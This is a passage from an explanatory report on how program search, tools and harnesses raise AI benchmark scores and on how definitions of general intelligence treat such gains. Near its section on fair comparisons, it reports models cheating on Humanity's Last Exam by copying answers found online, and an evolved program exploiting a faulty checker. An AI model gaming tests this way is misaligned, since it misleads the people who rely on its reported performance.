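Revising a program in response to its test results helped, as long as the system regularly started over. Filling the prompt with an archive of earlier programs did not help, because the system could then generate fewer programs within its budget, and each one brought a smaller improvement. Xu and colleagues had to adapt ShinkaEvolve to their setup, which may have affected its result, but a second archive-based system, OpenEvolve, also scored about 200 points lower than the short chains of revisions.

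A still simpler method keeps only the best program found so far and asks the model to edit it. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, used it to set a record for packing 26 circles into a square. This took an open model with 20 billion parameters and less than five hours on eight GPUs. The radii summed to 2.635983085, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. The previous published record had the same first eight digits. The method beat repeated sampling on this problem when both used the same number of model responses. The two did about equally well on a problem about sets of whole numbers.

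Repeated sampling can soon stop producing better programs. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared it with evolution on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users, with 64 proposals per run. Sampling improved little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept improving. Evolution probably used more tokens, but sampling leveled off so early that extra attempts might not have matched evolution's results.

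These studies support the basic loop more than the elaborate methods built around it. They are compatible with the FunSearch ablation, in which removing the feedback made results much worse, because FunSearch used a much weaker model that was unlikely to write a good program without building on earlier ones.

### From thousands of programs to a single model on ARC-AGI

The history of ARC-AGI shows how the value of program search can change as models improve. In 2019, Chollet published the first version of the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. Conventional programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules could solve up to half its puzzles, while GPT-4o solved only 5% when it answered directly, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

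Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had the same model write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. The system chose among them by whether they reproduced the example pairs, and had the model revise some that failed. It solved 50% of the public test set. The prompts also contained worked examples of careful reasoning, so sampling and checking do not account for the whole increase from 5%.

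Greenblatt's method scored 43% in a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, reports that accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. ARC Prize estimates that solving the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

Later systems used feedback to make better use of each program. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes an evolutionary version of Greenblatt's approach that took first place on the public leaderboard. A system that won ARC Prize's second-place paper award for 2025 also trained its language model on programs from its own searches, and solved 52% of the public test set. This training moves some of the skill found by the search into the model's weights.

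OpenAI's o3 overtook these systems on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 by reasoning at length in text. It did not overtake them on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, where Chollet and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, May 2025) report that it scored 3%. The table shows later results.

| Date | System | Type | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | Model | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Model | 37.6% |
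| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | Refinement loop | 54% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Model | 83.3% |
| 2026 | Imbue's Darwinian Evolver | Evolutionary search | 95.1% |
| 2026 | Confluence Lab | System built around models | 97.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Model | 95.8% |

The December 2025 scores come from ARC Prize, and the scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, Imbue and Confluence Lab come from IntuitionLabs. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra is ARC Prize's figure, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The scores may not all be for the same set of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

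In December 2025, the refinement loop was 16 points ahead of the best single model, but it cost about $30 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for the model. Single models then improved quickly with a smaller increase in cost. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72%, nearly twice the score of Opus 4.5, at $2.74 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. By November 2026, a single model had reached the level of the search systems.

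The latest scores therefore come mostly from the models' own reasoning, with no outside program that scores candidates and returns the best. That reasoning may still resemble a search for programs. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, the model wrote out each game's rules in logical form and invented its own shorthand (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Companies also rarely disclose how many attempts a model makes before it gives an answer. Explicit program search produced high scores on ARC-AGI-2 earlier, but it turned out not to be necessary for them.

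### Dividing the credit for a record

A record such as the 512-list cap set is strong evidence that the combination of model, search and checker works. Anyone can verify the set, and it cannot have come from the training data, because nobody had found it before. But the record alone does not show how the system would have performed with another model, a simpler search or a different description of the problem.

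How a problem is described can matter more than the search method. AlphaEvolve improved the bound in an uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. With that change, ShinkaEvolve and both simpler methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Expert advice in the prompt also matters. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three with most of it removed.

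People provide these descriptions and hints. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), however, scientists spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Mathematicians experienced with AlphaEvolve chose the 67 problems in Georgiev and colleagues' study partly to suit the system, which may explain some of the difference.

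In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the programs from 121 runs of four systems. The most common edit was to adjust a number in a program, although changes to the program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted. In runs of 100 steps, the final program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the search went into edits that did not lead to the final program.

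Published successes are also a selected sample of all attempts. FunSearch found the 512-list set in 4 of 140 runs on the cap set problem. At that rate, a group would have had a 3% chance of finding it in one run and a 44% chance in 20 runs. Readers can judge how reliable a method is only if its developers report the failed runs, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues did, and the problems on which it never succeeded, as Georgiev and colleagues did.

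### The need for a reliable score

The loop favors programs that score well on the checker, including those that do so by exploiting its mistakes. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions. The best program scheduled only three, but the checker accepted it, and it scored five times as high as repeated sampling. Once the group required all 300, evolution's lead over repeated sampling on that task fell to between 2% and 4%.

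A program can also do well on the tests used in the search and badly on new ones. On one programming contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that the search raised OpenEvolve's rating on hidden tests by 1,606 points but lowered ShinkaEvolve's by 1,610, even though ShinkaEvolve's score on the visible tests had gone up.

An accurate checker is not always enough for FunSearch to work well. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, it works best when the checker is fast, the score shows how close a program is to success, and the part that needs improving can be separated from the rest. Theorem proving lacks a score that shows how close an attempt is, because a proof checker usually reports only whether a proof is valid. Other AI systems have since proved major theorems without relying on this kind of score.

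Program search can still supply part of a proof. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. A second system, Deep Think, worked out why the construction was correct, and a third, AlphaProof, wrote the proof in a form a computer could check. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any mathematical discovery by AI needs either a computer-checked proof or an expert to confirm it.

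Outside mathematics and software, a reliable score is often slow or expensive to obtain. AlphaEvolve cannot work on problems that require manual experiments, and a search that needs thousands of attempts would be impractical if each one took a week in a laboratory. For a legal argument or a plan for a new school, people may not agree on what the score should measure.

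## Measuring the size and the source of a gain

Experiments so far measure gains in different units, such as exam points, perplexity and completed robot tasks, so it is hard to tell which addition helps most. One way to compare the additions is to work out how much extra training would have brought the same improvement. The gain also depends on the model, since a tool that greatly helps a weak model may do little for a strong one. Training with a tool may also improve a model's performance even when the tool is off.

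### Converting a gain into training computation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Calculating the gain takes four steps.

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the tool and measure the score again.
3. Estimate *C*′, the computation that a model without the tool would need to reach the second score.
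4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

A result of 5 means that the tool helped as much, on that test, as five times the training computation would have.

One example is Toolformer, a model from 2023 with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar, which took about 0.1% of the original training computation. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, just over 20 times as many as Toolformer's 1.5 × 10²² or so. Matching Toolformer without tools would have taken more computation than GPT-3 used, so the gain was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training computation.

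The result depends heavily on the test:

| Addition | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Factual knowledge, mathematics, dates | More than 20 |
| | Question answering | More than 7 |
| | Translation | 1 (no gain) |
| A text store, added to finished models as in RETRO | Predicting Wikipedia text | More than 43 |
| | Predicting web text | 8 to 17 |
| | Two other collections of text | About 1 |

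Davidson and colleagues took these figures from published results rather than running their own experiments. Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, so differences in training data may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far less text than developers now use for a model of that size. A better-trained model could probably have matched Toolformer with less computation than GPT-3 needed, which would make the true gain smaller.

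A high figure can also mean that extra training barely helps on the test. Davidson and colleagues compared a 39-point gain on HotpotQA from a harness called LATS with the 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, assuming that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train. If every tenfold increase adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They consider this estimate very uncertain because it extends a trend drawn through two models. The measure is meaningless for tasks that no amount of training would make possible, such as giving today's date, which requires a tool such as a calendar.

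Toolformer's result is now mainly of historical interest. The more recent *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* estimates a much lower multiplier, 3.56, for Llama 3.1 with a text store, though the tool and the test are different. Such estimates are difficult to make for the leading models of 2026 because their developers rarely publish how much computation they used for training.

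### Weak and strong models, with and without a tool

A gain measured on one model may not carry over to a better one. The simplest check is to test a weak and a strong model, each with and without the tool. These scores are invented:

| Model | Without tool | With tool | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Strong | 70% | 75% | 5 points | 5 of 30 (17%) |

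Suppose the tool is a Python interpreter. Out of 100 problems, the weak model gets 20 wrong through calculation errors and 40 because it misunderstands them. The strong model gets 5 wrong through calculation errors and 25 through misunderstanding. The interpreter prevents all the calculation errors but none of the misunderstandings.

The strong model gains fewer points partly because it makes fewer errors. If the interpreter had removed a third of them, as it did for the weak model, the gain would have been 10 points. It was only 5 because better training had already prevented most of the slips that the interpreter can prevent, so slips make up a smaller share of the strong model's errors.

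This makes it difficult to divide the credit between the model and the tool. Moving from the weak model alone to the strong model with the tool adds 35 points. If the developers add the tool first, the tool adds 20 points and the strong model adds 15. If they change the model first, the strong model adds 30 points and the tool adds only 5.

The compute-equivalent gain shrinks as well. Suppose the strong model took ten times as much computation to train, so that a tenfold increase adds 30 points. The tool's 20-point gain for the weak model then matches the gain from using 10^(20/30), or about 4.6, times as much training computation. If the trend continues, its 5-point gain for the strong model is equivalent to using 10^(5/30), or about 1.5, times as much.

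A very weak model may gain little, however, because using a tool takes some skill. Davidson and colleagues note that the small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use their tools. The gain may therefore rise at first as models improve and then fall.

### Harnesses that strong models build for weaker ones

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, made this comparison with real models. They had various models, most of them strong, build harnesses for a weaker model. The weaker model used these harnesses on four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In a typical question, someone leaves the room, another person moves an object, and the model has to say where the first person will look for it. Each builder received 195 questions with answers and could revise its harness several times before the final test on 3,900 questions.

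In 57 of the study's 72 runs, the harness was for GPT-5.4-mini. These harnesses raised its average score by 27.5 points, from 48.8% to 76.3%, and the best one raised it to 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness. As with Toolformer and GPT-3, a small model with help beat a larger one without it. To express this as a compute-equivalent gain, we would need to know how much computation it took to train each model.

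Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did much better than GPT-5.4-mini on three of the four tests. The table gives the scores without a harness, then with one from these five builders.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% → 89% | 49% → 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% → 73% | 82% → 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% → 70% | 75% → 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% → 71% | 98% → 96% |
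| Average | 48.8% → 75.0% | 76.1% → 87.1% |

The harnesses raised the score of the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, by 26.2 points and that of the stronger one, Gemini, by 11.0. They removed similar shares of the two models' errors, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. But almost all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, where it started no higher than GPT-5.4-mini. On the other tests it gained much less or did worse. Gemini's score fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, while GPT-5.4-mini's never fell. The size of the gain depended on how well a model already did on the particular test, not on how strong it was overall.

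Qian and colleagues call this a "headroom law" and report a correlation of 0.75 between the room for improvement and the gain. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a model that already scores 98% cannot gain more than 2 points. The losses on tests where Gemini was already strong are better evidence, because a ceiling on scores cannot cause a loss.

Much of the improvement came from code that answered questions in place of the weak model, GPT-5.4-mini. On BigToM, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of the questions without the model. In one run, a harness written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered nearly all the questions on the four tests this way and scored 87.9%. That score measures the quality of Opus's program, since GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to it. Across the runs with records of how many questions were answered in code, harnesses that answered more of them this way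 tended to score higher.

GPT-5.4-mini gained about 19 points from harnesses it built for itself and about 39 from harnesses built by GPT-5.5, so a stronger builder was not essential to a gain.

### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. Developers often report scores on it with and without tools, which usually include web search and code execution.

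| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 24.8% | 42.8% | 18.0 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 | 21% |
| GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 19.9 | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 20.3 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |

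The scores for the GLM models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 come from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, and those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which cites the developer. Powerdrill gives Claude Opus 4.6's score without tools, and Anthropic (2026) gives the score with tools. The Mythos Preview scores come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests.

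Mythos Preview, the strongest model without tools, gained the least from them by either measure. Among the other models, the gain did not shrink steadily as the score without tools rose. Of the four weakest models, the two stronger ones gained more. Without tools, DeepSeek's newer model scored 17.6 points higher than its predecessor, and it also gained slightly more from using them. The newer model may use tools more skillfully, or it may have had better tools.

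Differences in testing could explain some of the pattern, because each developer used its own tools and limits. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that other leaderboards often mix scores for the full exam with scores for its text-only questions. Wizwand, for example, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 28.4% without tools and 43.4% with them, but only the second figure is in its column for the full exam. The 15-point difference may therefore be between scores on different sets of questions.

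How often a model calls its tools is a poor measure of how much they help. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on questions about scientific images and gave them tools to run code and inspect the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. More intelligent models tended to make fewer calls, perhaps because they could do more of the work without tools.

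### Learning to do without the tool

A model that trains with a tool may learn to do some of the tool's work itself. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this using a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model. They trained two copies on the same questions by reinforcement learning and gave visual tools to only one. During training, they measured how much better that copy did with its tools than without them.

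The difference peaked at 6.4 percentage points early in training and later fell to 3.6. The model's score was still rising as the difference shrank, so Cui and colleagues infer that its accuracy without tools was catching up.

Only some of the benefit could move into the model this way. Suppose the kitchen robot takes a sharp photograph of a milk carton, and its software shrinks the image before passing it to the model. If the printed date is still legible after shrinking, a text-reading tool does a computation the model could learn to do. If shrinking has blurred the date, a tool that reads the original photograph supplies information the model never received. To separate these cases, Cui and colleagues ran the tools on the shrunken images and checked whether the results still led to the right answer.

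They then looked at questions the model originally failed but could answer with a tool. They counted a question as internalized if the copy trained with tools could solve it with the tools off and the copy trained without tools could not. For questions that needed only computation, the rate peaked at about 19% and then fell to 14%. For those that needed missing information, it stayed near 2%, which is no more than chance variation would produce. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers gave the model sharper images, which suggests that the missing detail was the obstacle.

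Cui and colleagues also designed a method to encourage internalization by withholding the tools more and more often during training. When a tool is unavailable, the model has to predict its output and is rewarded for coming close to the real one. This raised the internalization rate to 42% on questions that needed only computation, compared with 27% for withdrawing the tools abruptly and 13% for penalizing each tool call. With the tools off, the resulting model averaged 74.3 on 11 benchmarks, while a model trained without tools averaged 70.8. Some models that still used tools did better on tests of reading text and finding small details.

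Training a model to use a tool can also improve its performance without the tool (internalization), so a before-and-after comparison can overstate the tool's contribution. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study of models trained to use crop and zoom tools, which attributed over 70% of the gain to better performance without them.

Models do not always internalize the work of their tools. Bai and colleagues' mathematics model came to depend on Python, and Gai and colleagues' small models could not fully internalize a harness's search. A drop in tool calls also does not prove that a model has learned to do the tool's work. In *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model rewarded mainly for correct answers, with no bonus for using tools, stopped calling them altogether. The paper explains that each call could fail, so answering directly was safer.

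### What a comparison must hold fixed

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers measure the benefit of tools and of skills, which are reusable procedures or programs that an agent can load. The review and the studies above suggest holding five things fixed when measuring what a tool adds: the model, the budget, the number of attempts, the information supplied and exposure to the test questions.

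The model has to be the same because whether a question needs a tool depends on which model is answering. To identify the questions that needed one, Mao and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question from a model with its tools off and kept the questions it got right no more than half the time. They then collected eight more answers to each with the tools available. They labelled a question as clearly needing a tool if at least two correct answers used one and at most one did not. This label applied to 8,460 of the 24,921 questions in their final training set, but it holds only for that model, since a stronger one might read the same small text without a tool.

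Models tested with tools often get a larger budget as well. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam. Effort alone can change a score considerably. According to All Things How, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% on the exam at its lowest effort setting and 55.4% at its second-highest. That 12.4-point difference is larger than Mythos Preview's gain from tools.

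Zhang describes an experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues on agents that use websites. Three methods for learning from earlier tasks had appeared to help. The researchers then let the plain agent take 15 steps instead of 10 and removed unneeded material from its view of each page. With these changes, the plain agent matched or beat all three methods overall, often with fewer tokens. Zhang points out that a comparison with unequal budgets is valid for deciding whether to install a tool as it stands, but that budgets should be equal when judging whether the tool is the best use of the money.

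If the version with a tool can try again after a failure, the version without it should get the same number of tries. Researchers also need to repeat the whole test, because a model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Suppose a tool is useless, and a model solves each task half the time with or without it. If each version is run once, the tool will wrongly appear harmful on 25% of tasks, because the model will succeed without it and fail with it. With three runs of each version, the tool will still appear harmful on about 34% of tasks. Adding more tasks does not reduce this percentage, but more runs per task make the estimate of each task's success rate more accurate.

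A tool may also supply information that the version without it lacks. SkillsBench, a benchmark covered in Zhang's review, gives agents skills, which are instructions and programs selected for each task. These raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but agents that wrote their own skills did worse than with none in all three setups tested. The gain therefore depended on what the skills contained, just as GPT-6 Astra's success with touch depended on how the harness presented the force readings. In Qian and colleagues' study, the builders saw 195 questions with answers, while the model without a harness received only a simple prompt, so part of the gain may come from those examples.

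The 195 examples also seem to be among the 3,900 test questions, since those are all the questions in the four tests. Even a harness that had memorized all 195 would gain only about 2.6 points from them, compared with the average gain of 27.5.

Web search creates a more direct risk, because a model may find the answers to a published test online. For Mythos Preview's run with tools, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the transcripts for answers taken from such sources, and any confirmed case counted as a wrong answer. In Opus 4.6's own results, a better check found three more cases of cheating, and Anthropic lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The new score corrects only for cheating that the check could detect.

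## What definitions of general intelligence say about a model with tools

Whether a gain from a tool is progress toward general intelligence depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. Four influential definitions lead to different conclusions about the same three additions: a calculator, a search engine and a ready-made policy for a robot arm. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a system only by its results or also by what it started with and how it works.

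### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about a billionth.

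The formula does not refer to an agent's internal workings, so a model and its tools can count as a single agent and get credit for whatever they achieve together.

The three tools help in environments with very different weights, however. Arithmetic follows from short rules, so some environments that reward it have short descriptions, and a calculator raises the score if the model would otherwise make mistakes there. A search engine helps where success depends on facts such as birth dates, and a program that describes such an environment has to contain those facts. At 20 bits per fact, ten unrelated facts reduce the weight by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Environments where the robot policy helps also get little weight, because a kitchen takes far more bits to describe than the rules of arithmetic.

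This result is odd, since most people would find a search engine more useful than a calculator. It comes from Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is the best one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. A language with a built-in encyclopedia would give factual environments shorter descriptions, and so more weight.

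Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the measure's exact value in the limit, which makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also judge a system by its results, but they compare it with people. Their *Levels of AGI* (2023) rates artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance, meaning how well a system does a task, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A "competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to earn that rating.

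*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. A correct answer counts equally whether it came from the model's weights or a web page.

A tool can leave the overall rating unchanged. Morris and colleagues have not fixed a list of tasks, but suppose for illustration that the list has 100 tasks and a model reaches the competent standard on 45. A calculator that makes the model superhuman at arithmetic raises that count to 46 at most. A search engine that brings ten more tasks up to the standard raises it to 55, which is enough for a competent rating.

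Morris and colleagues say physical skills make a system more general but do not require them for AGI, so a robot policy matters less in their scheme. They do require the ability to learn new skills, which none of the three tools provides.

The definitions that compare a model with people leave open whether those people may use tools too. A model with a search engine might beat a skilled adult who works from memory but lose to the same adult with a browser.

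*Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the scheme for rating generality as only narrow or general, and propose five levels instead. With only two levels, a tool that lets a model do five new tasks may look no different from one that lets it do five hundred. The scheme also ignores process, but according to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Morris and colleagues would consider a definition that involves processes if research into the inner workings of models made those processes measurable.

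### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or training. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

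Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the training examples do not provide. Prior knowledge is the share the system contained at the start, and experience is the relevant information it gained while learning. The full version defines all three using program lengths, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

Suppose two robots learn to sort a new kind of carton equally well, on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. One started with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other came with a policy that could already sort similar cartons, which gave it prior knowledge of 0.9. It needed experience of 0.1, so it scores 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.6, less than a third of the first robot's score for the same performance.

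A robot policy can still count if the model combines its movements to do something the developers did not prepare for. Systems also score higher on Chollet's measure if they learn from little experience. GPT-6 Astra improved on a real robot after a single demonstration per task, which fits Chollet's idea of intelligence better than a library of finished skills does.

A model gets little credit for using a calculator on a multiplication test, because the calculator contains nearly the whole solution. It can get more credit when arithmetic is a small part of an unfamiliar problem, such as working out from a few example bills how an electricity company calculates its charges. In that case, the calculator adds only a little prior knowledge but may save a lot of trial and error.

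Whether a search engine's store of text is part of the system matters less than one might expect. The relevant text counts as prior knowledge if the store is part of the system, or as experience once the model reads it if the store is separate, and both are in the denominator. Search therefore adds little intelligence by this measure when it finds the finished answer, but a model that reads the manual of a new programming language and then writes programs unlike any in the manual has gained a skill efficiently.

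Some researchers find this definition too narrow. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that there is nothing more to intelligence.

### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks this down into ten abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and scores each out of 10. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, memory, vision and speed. A total of 100 would mean AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

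The detailed scores give an idea of what tools could add for GPT-5.

| Ability | GPT-5's score | Maximum | Tool that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 2 | Calculator |
| Culture, including current affairs | 1 | 2 | Search engine |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 0 | 4 | Search engine |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 10 | Searchable record of past conversations |
| Controlling a body | Not tested | – | Robot policy |

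GPT-4 already had full marks for arithmetic, so a calculator would not have raised either model's arithmetic score. A robot policy would not count toward the score, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts.

How memory is treated matters much more. If GPT-5 received every point that search and a record of past conversations might help with, its total would rise from 57 to 72. Hendrycks and colleagues would not award those points so readily. They test for specific abilities partly because a system can often pass a general test by compensating for an ability it lacks.

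### Memory outside the model

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". One of their two examples concerning memory is the use of very long inputs. A developer can put a whole project into a model's input every time, so the model appears to remember the project although it has retained nothing from the day before. This takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails for work that builds up over days or weeks.

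The other example is retrieval, which in their view masks two weaknesses. It makes up for the unreliable recall of stored facts that Calderon and colleagues measured. More seriously, it hides the lack of a memory that changes with experience. A new employee can learn what happened last week by reading the notes, but an employee who did the work may also have become better at it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might require a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

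*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) takes the criticism further, describing long inputs and retrieval as ways "to fake persistence". It also objects to giving every ability the same weight, which means a system with no long-term memory could still score 90 out of 100. The paper doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give a reason to count an outside store as part of the mind that uses it. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and goes there too. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark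 and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto before he looks it up, because the note guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

They do not extend this to every book Otto could consult. The notebook counts because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it and trusts it without checking. They add, more tentatively, that he must have accepted the information earlier.

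The kitchen robot's milk log could meet the main conditions if the harness read it before every errand and the model relied on its dates. A web search engine meets them less well, because the model does not always use it and has to assess which pages are reliable.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make the best-known objection, arguing that something can be connected to a mind without being part of it. For example, a mathematician may need a pencil to finish a proof, but the pencil does not think. They add that human memory works differently from a notebook in some ways, such as recalling the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle. Clark replies that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because of the role its contents play in his life, not merely because he is connected to it.

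If what matters is the role a tool plays, the case for counting retrieval as memory is weaker than it first appears. Otto's notebook replaces his memory for facts, but Hendrycks and colleagues are also concerned with learning from experience. A fair test would give a system several weeks of work with a searchable record and check whether it became better at new tasks, not just at repeating old ones. Cook and colleagues' database system improved greatly with such a memory, but it was tested on questions it had practiced.

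Requiring a model to store new facts in its weights can also be too strict, because training them in can damage its old abilities. An outside store may be the better design for remembering facts, even if it does not amount to learning.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its rules on harnesses

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's definition, and its organizers have had to decide which additions to a model are fair. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of ten people completed every level the first time they played it.

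The score for a level is based on the number of actions:

score = (human actions / AI actions)².

A model that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the baseline and gives more weight to later, harder levels. It does not count reasoning or tool calls as actions. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a model needs, but not how much computation or prior knowledge it uses. ARC Prize controls prior knowledge separately by using games that require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, keeping most of the games private and restricting harnesses.

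When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every model on its official leaderboard the same short prompt and no tools. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a harness for the benchmark's games. To show how misleading a harness can be, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while seeing only three of the public games. On a version of TR87, a game the researchers had not seen, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concludes that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games, but the TR87 result suggests that some of it does, though unreliably.

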